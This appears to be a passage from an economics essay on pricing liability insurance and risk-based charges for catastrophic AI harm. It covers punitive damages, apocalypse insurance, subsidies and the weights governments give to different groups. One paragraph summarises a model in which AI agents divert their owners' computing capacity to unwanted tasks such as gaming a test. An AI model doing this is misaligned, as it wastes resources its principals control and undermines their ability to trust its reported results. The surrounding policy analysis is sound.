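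Courts also undervalue some of the harm below the limit. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil says that American damages for a death tend to be lower than the roughly $10 million per life that regulators use, largely because they leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. At the regulators' figure, a disaster that killed 10,000 people would do $100 billion of harm. If courts awarded $4 million per death (an invented figure), damages would be $40 billion, and insurers of the layer from $15 billion to $100 billion would pay $25 billion instead of $85 billion. With a 0.1% chance of such a disaster each year, the fair premium for that layer would be $60 million a year lower, although just as many people would die. A full-cost premium would add back the $60 million.

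Other people, such as workers laid off in the slump after a disaster, lose money without suffering any injury or property damage. Courts in the United States and Britain generally don't award damages for such losses. If the $100 billion disaster also cost the economy $2 trillion in output, that alone would add $2 billion a year to the expected harm, more than seven times the total in the example. A regulator should hesitate to charge a developer for all of the lost output, because some of it would come from other people's mistakes, such as investors panicking or the central bank responding slowly. But leaving the slump out altogether would set the charge for it at zero, which is almost certainly too low.

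### When one failure leads to others

Bank regulators have faced a similar problem with deposit insurance, which repays customers when their bank fails. Acharya, Santos and Yorulmazer (2010), in *Systemic risk and deposit insurance premiums*, argue that a bank should pay more than the fair premium when its failure could spread. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of failing each year, and its failure would cost the deposit insurer $2 billion and the rest of the economy $3 billion. The fair premium is $20 million a year, but the total expected harm is $50 million.

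A fair premium already includes part of what looks like an extra charge for systemic risk. A deposit insurer can usually sell a single failed bank to a healthy rival and recover much of its payout. In a crisis there are few buyers, so each failure costs the insurer more. Lee, Lin and Tsai (2015), in *The pricing of deposit insurance in the presence of systematic risk*, estimate that premiums based only on each bank's own risk of failure are too low to cover the insurer's losses. Raising them to cover joint failures makes them fair, and a charge for damage to the wider economy would be added to that fair premium.

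Banks often fail together. VoxEU shows that a large share of American bank failures since 1934 happened in three crises, and it warns that premiums which ignore shared risks encourage banks to take the same risks. In *Government Guarantees*, Richardson and Acharya (2009) propose basing premiums on a bank's systemic risk rather than its individual risk.

AI developers could herd too. Suppose two developers each have a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year. The chance that both have one in the same year is one in a million if each writes its own containment software and the two programs fail independently, but one in 1,000 if they use the same software and it always fails for both. Each developer's own risk is 0.1% either way, so a premium based on that risk gives neither a reason to avoid the shared software. But if two simultaneous catastrophes would do $500 billion more harm than two separate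 ones, because emergency services could not cope, the shared software would add about $500 million a year to the expected harm.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models this kind of shared risk across a whole economy. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to tasks their owners never wanted, such as gaming a test. Diverting more capacity raises the chance of a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output. AI investors treat that chance as fixed because one firm's effect on it is tiny. If one of 1,000 equal firms made an investment that raised the chance of a $1 trillion loss by one in 10 million, the expected cost would be $100,000, of which the firm would bear $100.

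In the single-industry version of Pinter's model, investors can build too much AI capacity, and a small coordinated cut then makes people better off. With two industries, the result can reverse. In one numerical example, a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare when applied to one industry and lowers it when applied to the other, because each charge changes prices and so changes what agents in both industries do. The model is too stylised to be used to set a premium, but it is a good reason to charge for risk itself instead of for the quantity of AI. Pinter also finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from new capacity to checking the agents' work can help, and a premium that fell when developers did more checking would encourage that shift.

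### How much activity, and how much care

The *level* of a premium, meaning the total bill, affects whether a developer offers a risky model and how widely it sells the model. The premium's *slope*, meaning how much the bill falls when the developer becomes safer, affects how much the developer spends on care.

To separate the two, let x be yearly spending on safety and H(x) the expected harm that remains. Society does best when the total, x + H(x), is as small as possible. If spending can vary smoothly, that happens when the last dollar spent on safety prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm:

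−H′(x) = 1

If the developer pays the full-cost premium H(x) and receives a fixed rebate R, its total cost is x + H(x) − R. Because R does not depend on x, the developer chooses the same amount of safety as it would without the rebate.

In the example, a flat rebate of $90 million cuts the full-cost bill from $270 million to $180 million, the same as the fair premium. The developer still adopts the $100 million measure, because doing so saves it $135 million by reducing its bill to $45 million. A one-third discount on the full-cost premium would also cut the bill to $180 million, but the measure would then save only $90 million, so the developer would not adopt it.

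The rebate has to stay fixed when the developer's risk changes. If the regulator reset it each year to equal the developer's charge for uncovered harm, a measure that halved that charge would also cut the rebate from $90 million to $45 million, and the developer's net saving would be back to $90 million. But if the rebate stayed fixed at $90 million, a developer that adopted the measure would pay $45 million for cover with an expected payout of $90 million, so its premium would be subsidised. A regulator that expected the developer to adopt the measure could instead set the rebate at $45 million from the start. The developer would then pay $225 million without the measure and $90 million with it, which is the fair premium for the safer developer.

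A rebate of any size, if paid to every firm in the business, keeps some firms operating that should stop. Suppose a model earns its developer $150 million a year before safety spending and premiums, and benefits nobody else. Even with the safety measure, which costs $100 million a year, the model causes $135 million in expected harm, so its total cost to society is $235 million a year. Under the full-cost premium, the developer would lose $85 million a year and withdraw the model. With the $90 million rebate, it makes $5 million a year and keeps the model running. A developer might also split itself into two companies to collect the rebate twice.

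*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* suggests that charging for the very largest losses would affect only the level of activity. It argues that a liability cap far above about $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful, because spending on safety against such rare events responds little to price. In the example, charging for harm above $100 billion raises the saving from the measure by $45 million, which changes the developer's decision only if the measure costs between $90 million and $135 million. The paper would be right if developers had no measures in that cost range and no measures that mainly prevent the worst disasters, like the containment in the earlier example. But it offers no measurements, and the answer could change as researchers invent better safeguards. Even if charging only reduced activity, that would be the right result for a model that does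 more harm than good.

High premiums can have perverse effects too. A bank charged more for deposit insurance may take bigger risks to recover its profits, or look for a way around the pricing formula. Shoukry (2024), in *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard*, examines a change to American deposit insurance premiums that reached banks at different times, so for a while they differed in how much they paid and in how steeply their premiums rose with risk. A government could create a similar comparison by introducing AI premiums in stages, but it would learn much less from a handful of large developers than researchers can from American banks.

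### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes collecting the missing charge through the courts, after an AI system has done a lesser harm. Ordinary damages compensate the victim. Courts can add *punitive damages*, usually for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil wants courts to award punitive damages whenever an AI system causes harm that could easily have been much worse. The award would reflect the expected uninsurable harm that the developer risked by releasing the system.

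In the interview with Filan, he imagines a system that carried two such risks when its developer released it: a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life, the first risk has an expected cost of $1 billion. With 8 billion people alive, the second has an expected cost of $80 billion.

The method fits the four-disaster example neatly. The uncovered harm is $90 million a year, and the $1 billion disaster has a 2% yearly chance. If courts treated every $1 billion disaster as a near miss and added $4.5 billion in punitive damages, the developer's expected cost would rise by exactly $90 million a year. If the liability policy had to pay those awards as well, the fair premium would rise from $180 million to $270 million, and the fair and full-cost premiums would be the same. (Some American states don't allow insurance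 against punitive damages.)

Weil thinks current policies reach at most about $10 billion, though his paper assumed that firms could insure losses of up to $1 trillion. He would start with a low estimate of the losses firms can insure and let developers prove that they can buy more coverage. A developer with a $100 billion policy would owe punitive damages only for the risk of harm above $100 billion.

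He prefers this to a *Pigouvian tax*, which charges for an external cost in advance. Such a tax works for carbon dioxide because every tonne does the same damage, whoever emits it. Two AI systems of the same size can carry very different risks, and he and Arnold argue that nobody can measure those risks in advance. He accepts that juries will make mistakes, but thinks their awards need only be roughly right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay.

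That defence is weaker when a developer can't pay a very large award. Suppose juries award $45 billion in one case out of ten and nothing in the others. The average award is the correct $4.5 billion, but a developer that can raise only $10 billion would pay only $1 billion on average. Compulsory insurance would solve this if the policy covered punitive damages up to the largest likely award.

Robin Hanson, an economist, earlier proposed a stricter formula, in which damages increase with the number of danger signs, from a fixed list, that a case shows. Insurers would find such awards easier to predict. Weil objects that the list is fairly arbitrary, that many of its items are matters of degree, and that the damages would match the real risk only loosely. He would welcome a better formula but doesn't think anyone has one yet.

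Trout has four objections to Weil's plan:

- It would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages. It might violate the constitutional right to due process, and it would require a change that affected the whole law of civil wrongs.
- Courts might struggle to find lesser harms that go together with uninsurable risks.
- Their estimates would be improvised and would vary widely, and they would leave out much of the available information.
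- Developers would get such an indirect and noisy signal that they might spend their money on lawyers instead of safety.

The legal objection is serious, and Weil himself notes that American courts limit the ratio of punitive to ordinary damages. In the four-disaster example the ratio is 4.5 to 1. In Weil's own example, a near miss that did $10 million of harm could lead to $81 billion in punitive damages, a ratio of 8,100 to 1.

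Trout's second objection applies to developers' behaviour as well as to the evidence. If courts always awarded $4.5 billion after a $1 billion disaster, a developer that halved the chance of such disasters would save $45 million a year in expected punitive damages, even if the $1 trillion disaster stayed just as likely. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that firms could have a strong incentive to eliminate the warning shots without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He answers that the award should depend heavily on how far preventing the lesser harm would also have prevented the greater one. This would fix the incentive, but juries would have to estimate another number that nobody has measured.

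Trout's own solution is the risk-based fee for each training run, which he describes as a kind of Pigouvian tax. The developer pays it even if no near miss ever happens, whereas under Weil's proposal, courts would have collected nothing if the first serious accident is also the catastrophe. The fee requires an estimate of the risk in advance, which Weil hoped to avoid. But Weil also wants compulsory insurance, partly so that developers who dismiss the danger have to convince a more cautious insurer. That insurer would need much the same estimate to set its premium, because it would have to predict the punitive damages. Unlike a tax office, though, it would lose its own money if its estimate was too low.

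A government that charged a full-cost premium could still use punitive damages when an accident revealed a danger the developer had hidden, but it should not use them for a risk the developer had already paid for. Weil has kept to his plan. Harvard College (2026) announced a February talk in which he would propose combining punitive damages with *strict liability*, under which victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless, and with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

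### Putting a price on extinction

Nobody could claim on a policy after human extinction, so the actuarially fair premium for covering it is zero. Trout points out that a government usually has a financial reason to charge for disasters, because it would end up paying for them anyway, but that this reason disappears when the disaster would destroy the government too. A government that considered only its own budget would therefore also charge nothing for the risk of extinction.

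Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who wants a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, describes a charge he calls *apocalypse insurance*. AI companies would have to pay everyone whose life they put at risk before they were allowed to take the risk. The payments would depend on each company's behaviour, so reckless companies could not afford to continue. Soares compares it to paying people for the small danger from aeroplanes flying over their homes. He doubts that the world could run such a scheme and offers it as a principle rather than a detailed policy.

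The writer Scott Alexander roughly calculated what AI companies would pay if they were charged for the risk of an AI apocalypse. He used superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of one before 2100, valued the world at 20 times its yearly output, or about $2,000 trillion, and spread the payments evenly over 77 years. The result is about $100 billion a year for all AI companies together, or around $12 for each person alive.

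Nearly everything in this calculation is open to dispute. Alexander calls it a vast underestimate because it leaves out the value of human lives. The next table adds a second valuation that includes $10 million for each of 8 billion people. It also applies both valuations to Weil's one in a million chance and to the 10% chance within a decade that Hubinger regards as too low.

| Chance of extinction | World valued at $2,000tn | World valued at $80,000tn |
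|---|---|---|
| One in a million, from one release | $2bn | $80bn |
| 0.38% by 2100, over 77 years | $99bn a year | $3.9tn a year |
| 10% within ten years | $20tn a year | $800tn a year |

The last figure is more than seven times everything the world produces in a year, so the charge would amount to a ban. Even for small risks, the valuation can decide whether a project should go ahead. Weil describes a developer with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world, and calls this a bad bet for the world. The expected gain is $50 billion. If the world is worth $80,000 trillion, the expected loss is $80 billion and he is right. If it is worth $2,000 trillion, the expected loss is only $2 billion and he is wrong, unless future generations also count. Whether a life in a poor country should be valued at an American figure also depends on the policy weights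 the government chooses.

Alexander has doubts about the whole idea. By his figures, anyone with more than a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe at least $1 million a year, and he isn't sure whether that is reasonable. The charge could also stop a project that had a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of making it a permanent utopia. Soares suggested that companies might pay partly with shares in the future value of their technology. Alexander replied that a company could then promise to keep 9% of the universe instead of 10% and call the difference its payment, without changing what it does today. Soares agreed that the proposal was underspecified.

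Consent is another difficulty. People accept money for small risks to their lives, but no sum would compensate most people for near-certain death, so the method fails if the danger is high. And because the companies put everyone at risk at once, one person who refused every offer could block the scheme.

Still, a regulator could use a charge for extinction to encourage care without collecting most of the money. Suppose one developer accounts for a fifth of the danger and owes $20 billion of Alexander's $100 billion. With a flat rebate of $19 billion, it would pay $1 billion. Because the rebate is flat, the developer would still save $200 million by cutting its risk of causing extinction by 1%. The weakness is measurement, because an expert panel could not reliably detect a 1% change in such a small probability. A developer that could save $200 million by making the panel slightly more optimistic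 might find that cheaper than reducing the risk. A regulator would do better to give fixed reductions in the charge for specific safeguards that it can inspect.

### Counting the benefits as well

The case for a lower premium also rests on effects on other people. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* gives AI's wider benefits as a reason to keep premiums affordable. The argument has force, because a developer that pays for all the harm it does to others but earns nothing from the good it does them may withdraw a model that is worth having.

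Suppose the model that earns its developer $150 million a year also brings $110 million a year in benefits to people who pay nothing for it. With the safety measure, its total value is $260 million a year and its total cost is $235 million, so society gains $25 million a year if the developer offers it. The outcome depends on how the government sets the price.

| Policy | What the developer does | Its profit | Gain to everyone together |
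|---|---|---|---|
| Fair premium | Withdraws the model | 0 | 0 |
| Half the fair premium | Offers it without the safety measure | $60m | −$10m |
| Full-cost premium | Withdraws the model | 0 | 0 |
| Full-cost premium, plus a payment of $110m for the benefits | Offers it with the safety measure | $25m | $25m |

Halving the fair premium keeps the model available, but it also halves the reward for safety, and people end up worse off than if the model did not exist. Paying the developer directly for the benefits keeps both the model and the safety measure. A flat rebate of $90 million on the full-cost premium would have the same result here, but it would also keep available the otherwise identical model that benefits only its developer and costs society $85 million a year more than it is worth. The developer of that model would receive nothing if the payment were tied to the benefits.

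Nobody knows how to measure the benefits of a general-purpose technology, as supporters of cheap premiums can point out, but they need the same estimate to decide how large a discount the benefits justify. The developer already receives much of the value through the prices its customers pay, and only the rest is an external benefit. Soares adds that if a rival would soon have offered the same thing more safely, the developer's contribution is only that the benefits came a little earlier. Getting a cure six months sooner can still be worth a great deal, but much less than the cure itself.

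Developers can't charge for all the benefits of their safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The supplier may spend less on safety than would be best for the market as a whole, because its fees don't capture everything that the other firms and their customers gain. The paper covers only everyday errors and expressly excludes catastrophes. The shortfall is probably worse for catastrophes, because bystanders, unlike the travel agencies, pay the supplier nothing. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety raises safety spending, but a strict minimum reduces profits and could drive the supplier out of the market.

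A government could avoid some of that loss by paying for part of the safety work. Trout would use revenue from the fees he proposes to match developers' contributions to shared safety research, and would give more public money to projects that several developers support. The research would make it cheaper for developers to reduce their risk, while their fees would still rise with any remaining risk.

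## Deciding whose gains and losses count for how much

The full-cost premium of $270 million a year gives every dollar of harm equal weight, whoever suffers it. Governments rarely weigh harm this way. They may care more about injured bystanders than about shareholders, or more about their own citizens than about foreigners, and either preference would change the premium they choose.

### The weighted objective

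A *policy weight* is how much a gain or loss of one dollar to a given group counts in the policymaker's objective. Let the weights be d for developers, u for users, t for taxpayers, v for domestic victims, f for foreign victims and n for future people. The value of an insurance scheme is then:

Value = d × profit + u × users' gain − t × (1 + c) × public cost − v × domestic harm − f × foreign harm − n × future harm

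- *Profit* is what developers keep after paying for premiums and safety.
- *Users' gain* is what the technology is worth to people beyond what they pay for it.
- *Public cost* is the money the government puts in, minus any charges it collects. Taxes discourage work and investment, so raising a dollar costs taxpayers more than a dollar. The extra amount, c, is the *cost of public funds*.
- *Domestic harm* and *foreign harm* are losses for which the victims receive no compensation. Harm that the insurer pays for appears under profit instead, because the developer's premium pays for it.
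- *Future harm* falls on people who are not yet born.

Only the ratios between the weights matter, so d can be set at 1. A developer then acts on the government's weights when its premium equals the fair premium plus the weighted harm above the policy limit. In the four-disaster example, the fair premium is $180 million and the uncovered harm is $90 million. The last two columns concern the safety measure that costs $100 million a year and halves every risk.

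| Weight on uncompensated victims | Premium | Saving from the measure | Does the developer adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | $270m | $135m | Yes |
| 2 for everyone | $360m | $180m | Yes |
| 1 at home and 0 abroad, with 90% of the uncovered harm abroad | $189m | $94.5m | No |

Halving the developers' weight would have the same effect as doubling the victims'. A respectable argument for giving victims a weight of about 2 is that people who have lost a great deal need each remaining dollar more. If people dislike risk as much as in the earlier taxpayer example, a dollar becomes worth twice as much to someone whose spending falls by 13%.

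### When a transfer is worth making

If the government pays one dollar of a developer's premium, the developer gains a dollar with weight d, and taxpayers lose 1 + c dollars with weight t. Purely as a transfer, the payment is worth making only if:

d > t × (1 + c)

*Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1994) puts c, the extra cost of raising each dollar in tax, at about 0.3 in developed countries and higher in developing ones. The figure is rough, and it is also old because it relies on a 1990 review. If it still holds, free cover for losses between $15 billion and $100 billion would be worth $93.5 million a year to a developer and cost taxpayers about $122 million. To justify that as a transfer, a government would have to value a dollar for the developer's shareholders more than $1.30 for taxpayers. This would be hard to defend when the company might be worth a trillion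 dollars.

A subsidy can fail this test and still be worthwhile because it changes what the developer does. In the earlier example, a model brought $110 million a year in benefits to people who paid nothing for it. A payment of $110 million kept the model available and left society $25 million better off. The government would collect $45 million from the developer for uncovered harm, so the remaining $65 million would have to come from taxes. With c at 0.3, raising that money costs an extra $19.5 million, which reduces the gain to $5.5 million.

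The developer needs only $85 million to break even. If the government paid exactly that, the gain would be $13 million. But the government doesn't know the figure, and the developer has an incentive to exaggerate it.

The case for such a payment also depends on whether outsiders benefit. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions using public money to underwrite private technological risk when the technology, unlike vaccination, does not clearly produce a public good.

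### Why regulators give profit less weight

A developer that exaggerates its needs poses an old problem in the economics of monopoly. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) modelled a regulator that maximises a weighted sum of consumers' gains and the firm's profit. The regulator can't see the firm's costs, so it sets prices and subsidies based on the costs the firm reports.

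If the regulator values a dollar of profit as much as a dollar to consumers, it can let the firm keep the whole benefit of the market, which gives the firm no reason to hold back output. If the regulator values profit less, it accepts somewhat higher prices and lower output so that the firm can't profit as much from its private knowledge. Guo and Shmaya (2025) still give consumers at least as much weight as the firm, but they look for a policy that works fairly well whatever the firm's costs turn out to be.

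The cost of public funds has a similar effect even when the regulator gives shareholders' gains as much weight as anyone else's. *The Benefits of Extended Liability* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2005) models a firm that has no assets and can cause an accident, and a regulator that can't observe how careful the firm is. A fine can't deter a firm that has no money to pay it, so the regulator has to reward the firm for avoiding accidents. The reward usually exceeds the cost of the firm's care.

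When accidents are rare, the overpayment can be enormous. Suppose a developer with no assets could cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1% a year by doing $5 million of work that no inspector can see. The work would prevent $10 million of expected harm. But it would raise the chance of an accident-free year by only one percentage point, so the reward for such a year would have to be at least $500 million for the work to pay for itself. At that reward, the developer would collect an average of $495 million a year for work that costs $5 million.

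Even this scheme would be worthwhile if taxes did no damage and everyone's dollars counted equally, because the overpayment would only move money from one group to another. With c at 0.3, the scheme loses about $144 million a year. The regulator in Hiriart and Martimort's model therefore accepts less care than would be ideal. Giving profit less weight can thus reduce safety when rewards are the only way to encourage it. Lowering the premium when the developer installs safeguards an inspector can see avoids most of the problem, provided the developer has the money to pay the premium.

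Making investors pay for all the harm can also stop worthwhile projects when some of the profit is hidden from them. Boyer and Laffont study banks that must pay for their borrowers' pollution but can't observe the borrowers' profits. An AI project might earn $300 million, of which investors receive $200 million and the founders keep $100 million that the investors can't trace. If the expected harm is $250 million, society gains $50 million from the project, but investors who had to pay for all the harm would refuse to fund it. Boyer and Laffont find that partial liability does better than full liability in such cases, though it may still fall short of the best achievable result.

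Hiriart and Thomas (2015), in *The Optimal Regulation of a Risky Monopoly*, calculate that a firm able to pay will take the right amount of care if its fine equals the harm divided by 1 + c. For a $100 billion accident and c at 0.3, the fine is $77 billion. It is lower than the harm because public money ultimately pays for the monopoly's precautions in their model. An AI developer's shareholders pay for its precautions, so the reduction would apply only if the government could otherwise have collected that money. Hiriart and Martimort allow a separate weight for victims, and a weight of 1.3 would bring the fine back to $100 billion.

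A regulator that cares mainly about customers may also press a firm to cut its costs. Laffont (1995), in *Regulation, Moral Hazard and Insurance of Environmental Risks*, warned that this pressure could lead firms to take too much risk. Hiriart and Thomas extended his model and found that a regulator can always encourage low costs and safety together, though it must sometimes let the firm keep more profit.

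### Fair prices and separate help

Disaster insurance raises the same conflict between households. Premiums that rise with risk encourage people to protect themselves, but they fall heavily on those who can't. In *Natural Disaster Insurance and the Equity-Efficiency Trade-Off*, Picard (2008) looks for a way to keep the incentive while compensating the people who would be worse off.

Some invented numbers illustrate his scheme. Of 1,000 households, 400 have a 10% yearly chance of a flood and 600 have a 2% chance, and a flood costs $200,000. The fair premiums are $20,000 and $4,000. If everyone pays the same premium, it is $10,400, and nobody lowers their premium by moving. Suppose the government instead lets insurers charge for risk, subsidises the high-risk premium back down to $10,400, and taxes low-risk policies to pay for the subsidy. If 100 high-risk households can move for the equivalent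 of $1,000 a year, they will, because the low-risk premium with tax is then about $8,100. They each save about $1,300 a year after paying for the move, households that were already safe save about $2,300, and nobody pays more than before.

The scheme works only if enough people in dangerous areas can protect themselves cheaply. Picard's rough calibration suggests this is plausible for new buildings exposed to floods. At a 3% interest rate, his condition holds if the average extra cost of building in a safer place is less than 70% of the value of the property that a flood would damage. At 5%, the limit is 42%. He also shows that subsidies do less damage when the government can identify people who have no cheap way to reduce their risk, because the premium acts as a fixed tax on them and doesn't change their behaviour.

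An AI developer that has published a model for anyone to download is in a similar position, because it can't recall the copies. Premium relief for that release would not make the developer any less careful with it. But developers who expected such relief would have less reason to hesitate before publishing their next model.

Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Howard Kunreuther made a similar argument about American flood insurance in 2011. According to *Disaster Risk Financing through Taxation* (Niakh, Charpentier and colleagues, 2025), Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther argued for risk-based premiums combined with targeted subsidies. For example, a household in need might receive a voucher while its premium still reflected the danger of its location. The equivalent for AI would be a flat rebate for small developers.

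Kaplow and Shavell (1993), in *The Efficiency of the Legal System Versus the Income Tax*, argue more generally that a government can redistribute money more efficiently through the income tax than through legal rules, even though the tax discourages work. A legal rule that favours poorer people also discourages work, because people lose the advantage as they earn more, and it distorts the behaviour it governs as well. Economists call this *double distortion*.

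The $360 million premium is open to this objection. It would lead the developer to buy a measure that costs $150 million a year and halves every risk. The measure would save $90 million in insured losses, so its net cost would be $60 million, and it would spare uncompensated victims $45 million of expected harm. A government could instead tax the developer $60 million and give the money to the people at risk. They would be $15 million better off than with the measure, at the same cost to the developer (leaving aside the cost of collecting the tax).

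That answer assumes that $45 million in cash is as good as avoiding $45 million of expected harm. This may be true for small losses, but people facing death or ruin would probably want much more, so a weight above 1 can reflect the severity of a loss instead of a wish to redistribute. The money would also have to reach the victims in advance, when nobody knows who they will be.

Critics have generally tried to narrow Kaplow and Shavell's claim rather than overturn it. *Why the legal system is not necessarily less efficient* accepts that the claim sometimes holds, but argues that it applies much less widely than its supporters suggest. Fujitani's (藤谷) Japanese review of the debate, *法制度の効率性と租税法の役割*, finds no economists or lawyers who reject the result entirely among those who judge policy by its effects on welfare. Most object to stating it more broadly than the model allows. The model also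 leaves open how the law should treat inequalities other than income.

Kaplow and Shavell give a good reason not to adjust an AI premium for differences in income between domestic shareholders, users and victims. The most important limit on their argument here is that a government can't use its income tax to compensate people outside its tax system, so the argument is much weaker for foreigners and future generations.

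### People without a vote

The assumption that 90% of the uncovered harm falls abroad is not extreme. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so most of the deaths in a pandemic would occur elsewhere, even if an American model helped start it.

Ignoring foreigners' losses can also reduce the fair premium, as any other gap in liability can. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but it raised the question of which country's law should apply. If 90% of the harm in each of the four disasters fell on foreigners who could not recover damages, the fair premium would drop from $180 million to $27 million.

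A government has some reason to put its own citizens first, since they elect it and pay for it. That reason is stronger when the government hands out benefits than when it permits harm. Most people accept that a country may spend more on its own schools than on foreign ones, but few would accept it letting a factory poison a river because the people downstream live abroad. A government could therefore limit a subsidy to products that help its own citizens and still charge developers for all the harm they risk causing abroad.

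Governments that care only about their own citizens can still leave them worse off by ignoring harm to foreigners. Suppose ten countries each have one developer like the one in the example, and each developer's uncovered harm is spread evenly across all ten. If each government counts only its own citizens, it values the $100 million safety measure at $94.5 million, and no developer adopts it. If all ten developers adopted it, each country would save $90 million in insured losses and $45 million in uncovered harm, including $40.5 million from safer developers abroad. After paying for the measure, each country would gain $35 million a year. The countries could agree to this in a treaty. Alternatively, each could charge each of the ten developers $9 million a year for the risk to its own people, as a condition of selling there, which would bring every developer's bill to $270 million. But poor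 countries with small markets would have trouble collecting.

An efficient scheme may not count everyone's gains and losses. An arrangement is *Pareto optimal* if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Escobar and Chong (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Centralized Risk Sharing with Multiple Agents*, point out that the weighted sum behind such an arrangement may give some participants a weight of zero. Group totals can also hide differences between members, so a single figure for "victims" could fail to show that a scheme protects one country well and another hardly at all.

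Technical choices can also give some people less weight. If officials value a life in proportion to national income, a death in a country with a tenth of American income counts for a tenth as much. Discounting similarly makes harm to future people count for less. At 3% a year, a dollar of harm in 100 years counts for 5 cents today, and at 1% it counts for 37 cents. Part of a discount rate is easy to defend, because money invested now can grow and later generations may be richer. But any part that reflects only the later date of the harm gives less weight to the people who suffer it.

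When the danger is extinction, the weight given to future people can decide whether a gamble looks worth taking. Weil's example sets a possible gain of $100 billion against a one in a million chance of destroying the world. The gamble looks good if the world is worth $2,000 trillion, but bad to a regulator that also places the same value on each of more than 24 later generations. Philosophers disagree about whether people who would never be born lose anything, so giving weight to them is much more controversial than giving weight to children who will inherit a damaged world.

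### Weights that come from lobbying

Developers can hire lobbyists, while the future victims of an accident don't yet know who they are. A low premium may therefore reflect political influence even if officials defend it with a formula. Working out the weights that a decision implies is one way to check. The $100 million measure saves $90 million in insured losses and spares other people $45 million of harm. If a government knew this and still chose a premium that let the developer refuse the measure, it would be valuing each dollar of harm to uncompensated victims at less than 22 cents.

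Officials can openly justify some favourable treatment of developers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* argues for keeping premiums down partly so that new companies can enter the market, which in effect gives extra weight to future competitors and their customers. That reason supports helping small entrants, but not giving the same discount to companies that already dominate the market. A government that relies on an ethical reason should also be willing to apply it to other dangerous industries with weaker lobbyists.

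Compulsory insurance may reduce the influence of lobbying because an insurer loses its own money if it charges too little. *Modeling the Choice Between Regulation and Liability in Terms of Social Welfare* compares compulsory full insurance with regulation that the regulated firms can capture. Either can be better, depending on factors such as the cost of precautions, the chance of an accident and the cost of public funds. But a private insurer offers little protection against lobbying if lobbyists can persuade the government to pay part of the premium or lower the required cover. A government could make such pressure visible by publishing the weights it gives to different people's gains and losses, and by showing beside its chosen premium what the premium would be if everyone counted equally.

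### Who finally pays

The company that pays the premium may not bear its cost. Hiriart and Martimort use an *equivalence principle*, under which it doesn't matter who first bears a fine if the companies can shift it between themselves by contract. A developer might likewise pass on the premium by raising prices, paying investors less or asking a business partner to share the cost.

How much reaches users depends partly on the form of the premium. A fixed annual bill doesn't make it more expensive to answer one more question, so a developer that already charges the most profitable price has little reason to change it. Shareholders bear most of such a bill unless it drives the developer out of business. A premium that rises with usage is different. In a competitive market, the users' share is roughly:

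Users' share = supply response ÷ (supply response + demand response)

If a 1% change in price changes the quantity supplied by 4% and the quantity demanded by 1%, users bear 80% of the premium through higher prices. For a $270 million premium, users pay $216 million and shareholders pay $54 million. Higher prices discourage uses of a dangerous model that are worth less than the risk they create, so they are not necessarily a fault in the scheme.

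Subsidies spread in the same way, so with these responses, 80 cents of each dollar of a subsidy tied to usage goes to users and 20 cents to shareholders. The test for a transfer then becomes 0.8u + 0.2d > t × (1 + c). If half the users live abroad and the government gives them no weight, a dollar of subsidy is worth 60 cents to it and costs taxpayers $1.30. To be consistent, a government that ignores foreign victims to keep its premium low should also ignore foreign users when it adds up the benefits.

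Taxpayers may also bear part of an unsubsidised premium. In the United States, a profitable company can normally deduct insurance premiums from its taxable income, so at the 21% federal rate a $180 million premium would reduce its tax bill by about $38 million. The deduction doesn't weaken the company's incentive to be safe if it can deduct safety spending too, because tax then reduces the cost of a safety measure and the resulting saving on premiums by the same percentage.

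### Solidarity among very large companies

Insurers and regulators also use "fair" to mean sharing the burden of losses more equally, which conflicts with actuarial fairness. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) call this *solidarity* in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*. In their scheme, a regulator chooses a number α between 0 and 1. Among customers who differ only in characteristics the regulator wants to protect, such as gender, the lowest premium must be at least α times the highest. When α is 0, insurers may charge fully for those differences, and when it is 1, everyone in the group pays the same.

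Niakh and colleagues report that insurance against natural disasters is compulsory in most Swiss cantons, with uniform premiums, so people in safer places help pay for those in more dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the public tends to accept some solidarity of this kind as long as premiums broadly follow risk.

The moral case for solidarity is strongest for people who, in Zhang and colleagues' words, are at higher risk "through no fault of their own". A woman doesn't choose her sex, and a family may have bought its house before anyone mapped the flood risk. AI developers, however, choose which models to build, how well to guard them and when to release them. Their shareholders chose to invest and can sell their shares. If one developer's fair premium is $60 million a year and another's is $180 million, charging both $120 million makes the safer company pay $60 million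 a year towards its rival's risks, which is hard to justify on grounds of solidarity.

Some differences in risk are not a developer's fault. For example, a foreign intelligence service might try to steal one company's model because of where the company is based. Solidarity gives the other companies some reason to share the cost of that risk, but they could do so without all paying the same premium for everything else. Small developers have a better claim to help with the fixed costs of inspection than to a discount on premiums for the risk they impose on strangers.

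Large developers may still want to pool their risks out of self-interest, since an accident at one could bring lawsuits and stricter rules for all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes compulsory cover only for the few developers at the frontier and suggests that they form a mutual, as nuclear operators did. It warns that the largest AI companies would insure themselves through *captives*, insurers they own, if the law allowed it. A common premium would be especially vulnerable to this, because the developer with the $60 million risk could halve its bill by leaving the pool. The remaining developer's premium would then rise to $180 million, the cost of its own risk.

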